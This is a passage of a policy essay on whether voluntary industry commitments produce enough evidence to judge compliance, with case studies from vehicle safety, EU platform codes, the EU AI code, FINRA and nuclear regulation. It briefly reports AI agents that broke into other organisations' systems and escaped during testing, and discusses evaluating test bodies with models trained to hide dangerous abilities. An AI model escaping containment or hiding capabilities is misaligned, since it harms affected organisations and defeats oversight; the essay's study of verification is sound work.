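NHTSA instead used its existing power to investigate defects. In June 2021 it ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving either self-driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report certain crashes if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. They had one day to report the most serious ones, and faced fines if they did not.

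The first figures covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022. Companies reported 130 crashes involving self-driving systems, including 62 reported by Waymo, and 392 involving driver assistance, including 273 (70%) reported by Tesla. Before the order, NHTSA had depended heavily on news reports, complaints and companies that reported crashes voluntarily. After the order, it could look for patterns and decide which to investigate.

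But the figures could not show which system was safest, as NHTSA warned, because companies did not have to report how far their cars had driven. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most of its rivals. A total of 273 crashes over a billion miles would be a much better record than 20 over ten million.

Companies also differed in how likely they were to learn of a crash. Many Teslas automatically transmit data after a crash, while some other manufacturers might learn of one only if a customer complained. Suppose two companies each have 100 crashes and report every one they know about. If the first learns of about 90 and the second about 15, the first appears to have six times as many crashes. The order brought the reporting rate in the earlier identity close to 100% but left detection rates as uneven as before.

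Companies could withhold parts of their reports as confidential business information, as Tesla did with its descriptions of crashes. Some reports were also incomplete. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports to NHTSA and agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The legal duty to report did not prevent the omission, but it gave the regulator grounds to punish it, which a voluntary self-assessment would not have done.

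Researchers at Waymo later combined crash reports with the company's own mileage and found that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Crash reporting was compulsory but disclosing mileage was voluntary, so a company with a poor rate could keep its mileage private. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, allowing more time to report and exempting some driver-assistance crashes, so totals from before and after the change cannot be compared without adjustment.

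### The EU's code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations agreed to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised, among other things, to label political advertisements, close fake accounts, help researchers and stop those who spread disinformation from earning advertising money. The Commission said it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory.

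Facebook, Google and Twitter sent the Commission monthly reports on their own work before the European elections of May 2019, and signatories published yearly self-assessments that October. Facebook, for example, said it had disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2019. Without knowing how many fake accounts had been created, how long each had been active and how many users had seen their posts, nobody could tell whether this was a success or a sign of how bad the problem had become. Worldwide totals were also little help in judging what happened in a single country's election, such as Slovakia's.

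Several evaluations followed in 2020. The national media regulators, working through their European group, found that the platforms had not provided enough detailed data by country to verify the claims. In its own assessment that September, the Commission credited the code with prompting platforms to adopt new policies, but found that they applied these inconsistently and that the code lacked common definitions. It also said there were no meaningful indicators of whether the policies worked, and that outsiders lacked the data for an independent evaluation.

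The Commission could therefore conclude that the platforms had done some of what they promised, but not that people saw less disinformation as a result or that the code had caused the new policies. The platforms had been under pressure over election interference since 2016 and might have adopted many of these policies anyway. Under the hate-speech code, outsiders at least sent in their own test reports.

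In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The audit and data provisions address almost exactly the gaps the evaluations had identified. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, although the act restricts conflicts of interest.

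The code continued alongside the law. A new version in June 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, with indicators that platforms were to report country by country. Signatories could leave without penalty, and Twitter did so in May 2023, but it remained subject to the act. In July 2025 the code became an official code of conduct under the act, so auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed.

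This gave platforms a reason to commit to less. Before the change took effect, several withdrew from individual commitments, including some on fact-checking. These withdrawals may make their compliance rates look better, just as an AI developer's rate would look better if it dropped the commitments it wasn't meeting.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

For AI, the EU legislated first. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which appeared three weeks earlier and sets out one way to fulfil those duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, so for a year companies faced no EU fines for neglecting their duties.

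The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risk", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

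Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). A year later Meta signed the Joint Commitment in Washington, which Duball describes as part of a self-regulatory framework. The two decisions are consistent with a preference for loose commitments over detailed ones, although Meta also had political reasons to please the White House.

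A company that refuses to sign the EU's code still has duties under the AI Act, whereas one that refuses an ordinary pledge has no duties under it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signing makes this easier because it brings what Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company that follows the code is obeying the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which specifies that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

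Signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Innes and Sam found a similar motive among the firms that joined the 33/50 programme. Here, however, members also give the regulator far more information than a typical pledge demands:

| Subject | What signatories must give the AI Office | What they must publish |
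|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approving it | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks |
| Report on each model | An unredacted copy by the time of release, with limited exceptions | A summary on the same condition, without sensitive details |
| Test transcripts | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing specific |
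| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing specific |

Much of this would help a regulator detect the problems described earlier. When a company revises its framework, it must explain how and why, so the AI Office can see when a threshold changes. Companies must also tell the Office how they expect their models to change over the next six months. The model report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, who still decide whether to publish their findings.

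The random transcripts are a good idea and can help a reader understand what a test involved, but five are too few to establish how often something went wrong. If a model behaved badly in 10% of the runs in an evaluation, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five showed it. The company also draws the sample itself, so the AI Office can't be sure it's random.

Signatories must assess, at least once a year after releasing a model, whether they have followed their own framework, and record every failure and the reason for it. That record would be very useful for measuring noncompliance. The code (Samwald et al.) explicitly requires companies to send the AI Office each new version of the framework, but it does not clearly require them to send this assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

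Outsiders see much less. They know who signed and can read whatever summaries the companies publish, with the sensitive parts removed. Because publication is required only when "necessary", each company makes the first judgement about whether to publish at all. The AI Office may learn a great deal about compliance without the public record improving much.

### What the first months of enforcement produced

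The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mätzler adds that the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it detect more violations.

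The summer's incidents were the first serious test. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about how their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. By November, the Commission was asking for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This was months after the first break-ins, even though the regulator had legal powers and both companies had signed a detailed code.

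Incident reporting had gaps too. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion, as Euractiv reported, but that case was already front-page news. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report about another case, the "RubyGems" incident. The Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

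It isn't certain that OpenAI broke the law, because the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If companies and regulators disagree about which incidents count, the number of reports will reflect how they interpret the law as much as how safe the systems are.

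The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The main legal obstacle is that the act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but several legal experts doubt that the act covers them.

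The code is broader than the law on this point. Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it goes on the market. A company could therefore have promised something the law does not require. But the Commission can fine it only for breaking the law, so that part of the code might be just an ordinary pledge.

The Office may not have enough staff to check what it receives. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to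 these duties. But each company could submit several long technical reports a year.

Uuk describes a November open letter to EU leaders that made a similar complaint. Its signatories, including three nonprofits and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Even when a binding rule requires a company to report, the regulator still has to check whether the report is true.

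The code is easier to evaluate than a pledge in one way, because the AI Office can demand information from Meta, which did not sign, as well as from the signatories, and could compare them. The office automatically receives more information from signatories, so it may discover more of their failures. Asking both groups the same questions and checking the same proportion of the answers would make this bias much smaller. There would still be too few companies to estimate precisely what signing had changed.

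### Did poor evidence delay the rules?

The cases don't support a simple answer. Better evidence did not reliably lead to faster or better legislation:

| Regime | What officials could judge | What they could not judge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers' agreement, 1998 | Whether the industry as a whole met its target | How much of the change the agreement caused, and emissions on the road | A binding rule in 2009 |
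| Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Which actions had probably begun before the pledge | The exact effect on health | The deal lapsed in 2015, and a separate sugar tax followed |
| Self-assessments for automated driving, 2017 | Who had published one | Whether the cars were safe | Compulsory crash reports from 2021 |
| Disinformation code, 2018 | Which policies platforms had adopted | Whether the policies worked | A binding law in 2022, with audits and access to data |
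| AI code, 2025 | Potentially, what signatories do internally | Whether their reports are true, without more checks | The law came first, and enforcement began in 2026 |

The car makers' agreement had the best official data and the longest gap before a law, 11 years. Poor evidence cannot explain that delay. By 2004 anyone could calculate that the industry had to improve almost three times as fast as before to meet its target. But the deadline was distant, and governments were reluctant to declare the agreement a failure until the deadline was near.

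For disinformation and automated driving, officials used binding rules to obtain information because they could not tell whether the industry was keeping its promises, or whether keeping them helped. NHTSA's order only required reports. This is a modest use of legal power, and justifying it requires showing only that nobody could tell whether the voluntary regime had failed, not that it had. A legislator who cannot find out which AI models have gone through the American testing framework could make the same argument.

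Poor evidence may also have caused some delay. The Commission promised in 2018 to assess how the disinformation code worked, and published its assessment about two years later. With good indicators from the start, it could have reached a conclusion sooner. But the Digital Services Act also covered illegal goods, hate speech and much else, so the Act might have taken until 2022 anyway. Nobody can observe when lawmakers would have acted, or what companies would have done, without a voluntary code.

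These cases are also weak evidence of how often voluntary periods end in legislation. People remember the car makers' agreement and the disinformation code partly because binding rules followed. Industry pledges that nobody evaluated and no law replaced are harder to find, but those may be the cases where a lack of evidence did the most to prevent binding rules.

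## Self-regulatory organisations: what they find and who gets to see it

A self-regulatory organisation could supply evidence that most of these regimes lacked, because it has its own inspectors and need not rely on what a company says about itself. How much a legislature can learn from this evidence depends on which companies the organisation may inspect and who may read its findings.

### Clubs and compulsory membership

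Membership of some of these bodies is voluntary. The American chemical industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, but a firm could leave the association and keep making chemicals. By contrast, a stockbroking firm that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has to stop doing business with the public. Federal law requires such firms to belong to a registered national association, and FINRA is the only one, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation*.

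Compulsory membership removes most of the selection effect at entry. Suppose an industry has eight AI developers, and two careless ones stay out of a voluntary organisation. Its inspectors can measure compliance only among the six members, unless the law makes the other two join. A company might still escape by changing its business, as when a stockbroker becomes an investment adviser, which FINRA does not regulate.

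Compulsory membership makes noncompliance easier to measure, but additionality becomes harder to estimate because there are no non-members to compare with members. It also does not remove the selection effect that arises when the body chooses which of its inspectors' findings to publish.

### What FINRA publishes

FINRA is a private non-profit body funded mainly by fees from its members. It writes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve. It examines firms at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. According to FINRA, in 2025 it had 3,184 member firms with 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to deal with customers.

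FINRA's best contribution to the public record is BrokerCheck, a free database of brokers. Firms have to report customer complaints, settlements and certain dismissals, and anyone can look up a broker's history. Because the database covers the whole profession, researchers can calculate rates of misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. No voluntary AI regime has produced data that would allow a similar calculation.

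The database has gaps because brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a complaint. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. The deletions therefore removed information that investors could have used.

Outsiders see much less than FINRA's examiners find. FINRA publishes formal disciplinary actions and general summaries of common problems, but not its examination reports on individual firms. FINRA's *Key Statistics* warns that the number of formal actions leaves out the many investigations that ended informally or with no action.

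That makes the trend in those actions hard to interpret. FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before and from more than 1,300 in 2015, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). A shrinking industry can't explain much of the latest fall, since the number of firms fell by only about 6% in four years. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be examining them less closely or settling more cases quietly. The examination reports would let someone compare what examiners found at similar firms in different years, but they are confidential.

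The SEC can see what FINRA finds, and it also inspects FINRA itself. GAO, which must review this oversight every three years, found that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, published after an earlier review, a former FINRA enforcement official called the SEC's oversight "a little loose" because it lacked formal, documented procedures, though she saw no sign of weakness in FINRA's examinations of firms.

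FINRA checks the brokers, the SEC checks FINRA and GAO checks the SEC, but the public gets only part of the findings at each stage. GAO finished its latest report on the SEC in July 2024 and that November published a version without the material that the SEC considered sensitive.

### What the NASD knew in 1990

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows what such a body can withhold. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was its main regulator. On Nasdaq, dealers called market makers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and made money on the difference, or spread.

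Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. For many shares, market makers by custom quoted only even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately resold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Market makers who quoted narrower spreads could expect phone calls from others complaining, and some of the others refused to trade with them.

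The SEC later reconstructed from NASD records and testimony what the organisation had known:

| Date | What the NASD learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | A committee discussed the custom, which one member called an "ethic", with NASD staff present | Left the matter to a trade association |
| June 1992 | A senior executive described the custom and the pressure on dealers in a memo to top management | Did not investigate |
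| August 1993 | *Forbes* reported the complaining calls, and the same executive told colleagues he believed this was true | Did not investigate |
| May 1994 | The press reported an academic study that suggested tacit collusion | Denied it publicly and sponsored research to discredit it |

The academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, had no access to the NASD's files. They had noticed in market data that odd-eighth quotes hardly existed for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they studied. Four years of private knowledge had not changed how dealers quoted, but publication did. A second paper, by Christie, Harris and Schultz, showed that within days of the press reports, dealers in several of the largest companies' shares began to quote odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

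The study, investor lawsuits and newspaper investigations led the SEC to open a formal inquiry in autumn 1994. Unlike the academics, its staff could subpoena dealers' recordings, and they went through thousands of hours of telephone calls. They also checked a large sample of trades between dealers and found that 6.7% were reported late without the late marking that the NASD's rules required.

The SEC blamed the NASD's failure largely on the market makers' influence. Committees of members had to approve a disciplinary case before staff could bring it, so the industry could veto enforcement against itself. The NASD also tried to control research about its own market. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication by paying $1,000. The reason given in an internal memo was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

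In August 1996, the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement instead of paying a fine, according to the SEC (1996). It also had to give the public more seats on its boards and protect its staff from members' commercial interests.

The case is good evidence that a supervisor with legal powers can uncover what a self-regulator has ignored, but weaker evidence that supervision works by itself. The SEC was already overseeing the NASD and acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct, yet it began its inquiry only after outsiders had found the pattern in data that neither body controlled. Outsiders can rarely do the same with AI companies, because there is no public data comparable to market prices that would show whether a developer monitored a training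 run.

### Who should control FINRA's board

FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 settlement. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board by one or two seats, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports. Public representatives, who now hold 12 seats to the industry's 10, would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. Industry members could also form majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

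FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient and bring in more expertise from different kinds of firms. It mainly argues that the old danger has gone, because the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and so FINRA no longer polices a market it owns. FINRA adds that its professional staff now decide on enforcement, that members take no part in judging cases, and that the SEC still supervises everything.

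The sale removed one conflict of interest, but the committees that could veto cases against their own members would have been a problem whoever owned the market. The enforcement reforms address that problem better than the sale does, though not completely. A board can still weaken detection without interfering in any case, for example by funding fewer examiners.

Critics disagreed about FINRA's independence long before this proposal. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry had substantial control even with a public majority on the board. By contrast, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA does not answer to the industry as a true self-regulator would, and that it also lacks the public accountability of a government agency. An industry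 majority on the board would address her first complaint but make the second more pressing.

The nominations committee may matter as much as the board. The board appoints its public members from that committee's nominees, according to a FINRA announcement (Mondo Visione, *FINRA Announces Appointment of Four New Board Governors*, 2026). If FINRA keeps this procedure and gets its new majorities, the industry could choose the people meant to represent the public.

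### Nuclear operators inspect each other in private

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. No law requires operators to join, but every operator of a commercial reactor has. The industry's mutual insurer expects membership and considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums, so staying out would be expensive.

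About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends roughly two weeks at a nuclear plant. Its members watch people work, look for weaknesses and compare the plant with the best in the industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The operator's chief executive receives the rating in confidence, and INPO has discussed ratings with all the chief executives together at a private yearly meeting.

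Joseph Rees explained why this pressure can work in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so a chief executive with a poor rating faced a room full of people whose businesses he was endangering.

Private pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the government's regulator acted in public. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

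INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly to its teams. This can improve safety while leaving outsiders with less evidence. Suppose a plant has 100 weaknesses. In a confidential inspection, staff help the team find 80 of them, but in a public one they are more guarded and the team finds 50. The operator can fix more problems after the confidential inspection, but outsiders learn of none, compared with 50 after the public one.

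A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to Public Citizen, had asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court let the NRC withhold them, ruling that the government may keep voluntarily supplied commercial information secret if its owner would not normally publish it. A government that relies on voluntary reports may therefore receive more information than it can share.

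For nuclear power, the public does not have to depend on INPO. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant and publishes most of their findings, except on security:

| Finding | Who sees it besides the inspectors | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's examination of a firm | The firm, and the SEC if it asks | Formal disciplinary action, if any follows |
| A broker's reported record | Everyone | The BrokerCheck entry, minus deletions |
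| INPO's rating of a plant | The operator, other chief executives and the insurer | Nothing |
| The NRC's inspection of a plant | Everyone | Most reports, and a rating of the plant |

Two sets of inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC's resident inspectors had caught the damage in the years it took to develop. But the workers found it during a crack inspection that the NRC had demanded from the industry, and the government later published an account of its own mistakes.

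American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO may deserve much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. And because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members.

INPO's methods would be harder to use in AI. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. AI developers are rivals, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors. If engineers from OpenAI and Google spent two weeks inside Anthropic, they would learn a lot about its other work as well as its safety practices.

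### The 2026 proposals for an AI body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American "Standards Body" for frontier models, with FINRA as his example. The industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

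The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released the weights. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. It would at first develop these tests with the companies and later build its own, which companies could not see in advance. Once the procedure is "shown to be effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

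The idea was popular with the companies it would regulate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised it, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants outsiders to test frontier models before release. Their support may be sincere, since an established procedure would be more predictable than the export controls and improvised requests of that summer. A test the leading companies helped design could also suit them better than it suits their smaller competitors.

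The administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and by mid-July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The president had not yet seen it, and the funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were unsettled. The administration has since completed its voluntary testing framework and signed the Joint Commitment, but neither created such a regulator, and Hassabis's compulsory stage remains a proposal.

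BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in promoting them, pointed out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that reviewing a company's models with its cooperation is different from holding it to account. Accountability also requires transparency, standards and an independent judgement about whether the company met those standards. Hassabis's plan could provide the standards and the judgement. It encourages companies to publish technical details of their models, but it does not require the body to publish its results.

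### Objections and replies

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three specialists, including a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared industry funding with the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. The danger is greater in a small industry because the regulator depends more on each member. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, whereas few of FINRA's 3,184 members could hurt it much by leaving.

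They noted that FINRA guards against such conflicts by having more public than industry members on its board. Less than four months later, FINRA asked to drop that safeguard. An AI body modelled on FINRA would have to decide whether to keep it.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because testing a frontier model, unlike examining a stockbroker, might produce information that a foreign government would want to steal. The body would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Officials could classify its most important findings, perhaps for good reasons, and the public would then know less about AI models than it does about nuclear plants. The paper also warns that developers currently grant access one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements, that few experts work outside the companies, and that there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

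They do not think any of this is a reason to delay. They propose that funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep developers from buying influence over the standard, but it would not ensure that anyone outside could read the results.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas accepts much of the case for delegation. In his paper's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he observes that the government has less expertise than the companies and makes rules too slowly. He thinks other countries might accept an independent system more readily than one run by the American government alone. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis questions whether allies would accept an American body funded by industry. Both could be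 right if allies distrust the American government and the AI companies about equally.

But Frazier also warns that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge. Courts usually let a private body exercise government power only under an agency that can overrule it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion without that review was probably unconstitutional. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market might face the same objection.

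The obvious answer to the constitutional problem is to give a federal agency the final say. This would slow decisions down, which matters when a review is supposed to take 30 days. But the agency would need to see the evidence for a decision before confirming it, which could force a private body to share, at least with the government, findings that it might otherwise withhold.

### How would anyone know that it had proven itself?

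Hassabis doesn't specify what would show that his procedure is effective and robust, or who would judge. Suppose that in its first year the body tests 40 models and passes them all, and no disaster follows. The models may have been safe, the tests may have missed the dangers, or the harm may not have happened yet. If the body instead fails ten models, it may have prevented disasters or delayed harmless products.

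The most direct evidence would come from models with known dangers. Outside researchers could train 20 models to have and hide a dangerous ability, then submit them without telling the testers which they were. If the body caught only 12, its detection rate for such models would be about 60%. Even if it caught all 20, it could still be missing up to about 15% of such models, by the rule of three. Real dangers may also be harder to spot than those researchers know how to plant.

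Other evidence would come from real models, and different people would hold it:

| Evidence | Who would hold it at first |
|---|---|
| How many planted dangers the tests caught | The outside researchers and the body |
| What the tests found, and how severe it was | The body, and the government if it classified the results |
| What developers changed as a result, and what they had planned to change anyway | The developers |
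| Whether models that passed later proved dangerous | Users, victims and independent researchers |
| Which frontier models nobody submitted | Anyone who could run the benchmarks, if the body published them and the thresholds |

The last row shows an advantage over the current testing framework, whose threshold may remain classified. Hassabis wants to update the tests, perhaps every quarter, with good reason, because old benchmarks become too easy. But pass rates from different quarters would not be comparable unless the body kept some tests unchanged.

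The voluntary stage is also a poor test of how the compulsory one will work. Companies that choose to submit their models have a reason to cooperate, and they may hold back the models most likely to cause trouble. A procedure that works well with them might fail with a developer that joins only because the law requires it and trains its model to pass.

The people with the best evidence are not neutral either. The body would gain power if its procedure became compulsory. Leading developers might welcome a lenient test that also bound their rivals, and could make a strict one look unreliable by withholding models or data. GAO could judge the regime instead, as it judges the SEC's oversight of FINRA, and could give Congress the findings it had to leave out of the public version. It would need access to failed tests and internal memos as well as summaries. In 1993 the NASD could have cited a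 fast-growing market and a steady supply of disciplinary cases as proof that it was doing its job, even though its top management had received a memo about the spreads from one of its own executives a year earlier.

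## Design choices that make a voluntary period informative

The people who set up a voluntary regime largely decide, before it starts, how much anyone will learn from it. For each report, audit or incident count they plan to collect, they can ask whether it would look different if companies were breaking their commitments. If a careless company would produce the same clean report as a careful one, the report can't help anyone tell the two apart.

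### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be complying well or badly, and the company then publishes a report that mentions no failures. A company that complies well would publish such a report 95% of the time, and one that complies badly would do so 85% of the time because it hides most of what goes wrong. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 95 that comply well and 85 that comply badly would publish clean reports. A clean report therefore raises the probability that the company is complying well from 50% to only about 53% (95 out of 180).

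If she sees an independent check instead, good companies still pass 95% of the time, but bad ones pass only 20% of the time. A pass raises her confidence to 95 out of 115, or about 83%. Bad results are also more informative when they come from a check:

| | Good companies with a clean result | Bad companies with a clean result | Confidence after a clean result | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
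| Self-report | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Independent check | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

These percentages are invented, but 85% is not far-fetched, since auditors hired by factories in Gujarat missed about seven in eight particulate violations.

More self-reports would not help much. Even if each were independent evidence, it would take 14 clean ones in a row to match a single clean check. A company that hides a failure in March will probably still be hiding it in June, so its second report adds less than its first.

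Designers can help most by making it harder for bad companies to produce clean self-reports. At baseline, a clean report leaves the legislator 53% confident that the company is good. That figure would rise to only 54% if good companies always produced clean reports, but to 70% if bad companies produced them only 40% of the time.

### Commitments, baselines and comparisons

Under a vague commitment, good and bad companies are almost equally likely to appear compliant. Nearly any developer could truthfully report having the "internal controls" that the Joint Commitment calls for. If developers had instead promised to monitor every day of every training run and to have a person review each serious alert within 24 hours, an inspector could count the days monitored and the alerts reviewed, and a company that skipped a week would have to admit it or lie.

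Precise commitments may attract fewer signatories. They can also go out of date within months and draw effort away from whatever they leave out. One compromise is to specify the result and the deadline, leave the method to the company, and revise the wording every year.

However precise the commitments are, researchers can't tell what the regime changed unless they know what companies were doing before it began and what non-signatories were doing before and after. Suppose signatories monitored 60% of training days before signing and 90% afterwards, while other developers went from 50% to 70%. Subtracting the other developers' 20-point gain from the signatories' 30-point gain gives an estimated effect of 10 percentage points. Without the earlier figures, the estimate would be 20 points, and without the non-signatories' figures it would be 30. The 10-point estimate assumes that signatories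 would otherwise have improved as much as the others did, which is hard to be sure of with so few companies.

Recording a baseline takes time, and companies that know it is coming may let their standards slip so that they can improve later. Inspectors could avoid both problems by reconstructing the baseline from old records, if the companies had kept them.

Companies that decline to join a scheme seldom volunteer data to it. Researchers could compare American factories that joined a scheme with those that didn't because both had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. A voluntary AI regime would need a similar reporting law alongside it, or a large customer, such as a government, that asks all its suppliers the same questions. Such a law could cover how developers use AI to build new models, which the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants them to disclose, according to *Policy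 proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Comparable figures from every developer would help outsiders see whether METR's findings at Anthropic were unusual.

### Records, checks and auditors

Inspectors can examine past conduct only if somebody kept a record of it. Records made at the time are more reliable than an account written after an accident, when the company already knows which facts will look bad. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

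Keeping records creates two problems that matter more than the expense of storage. An archive is a target for thieves, and staff who expect plaintiffs to read their messages may write less down. A regime could limit both problems by specifying what to keep, such as a list of every safety test and its result, every serious alert and the response to it, every version of the safety policy, and a random sample of other records.

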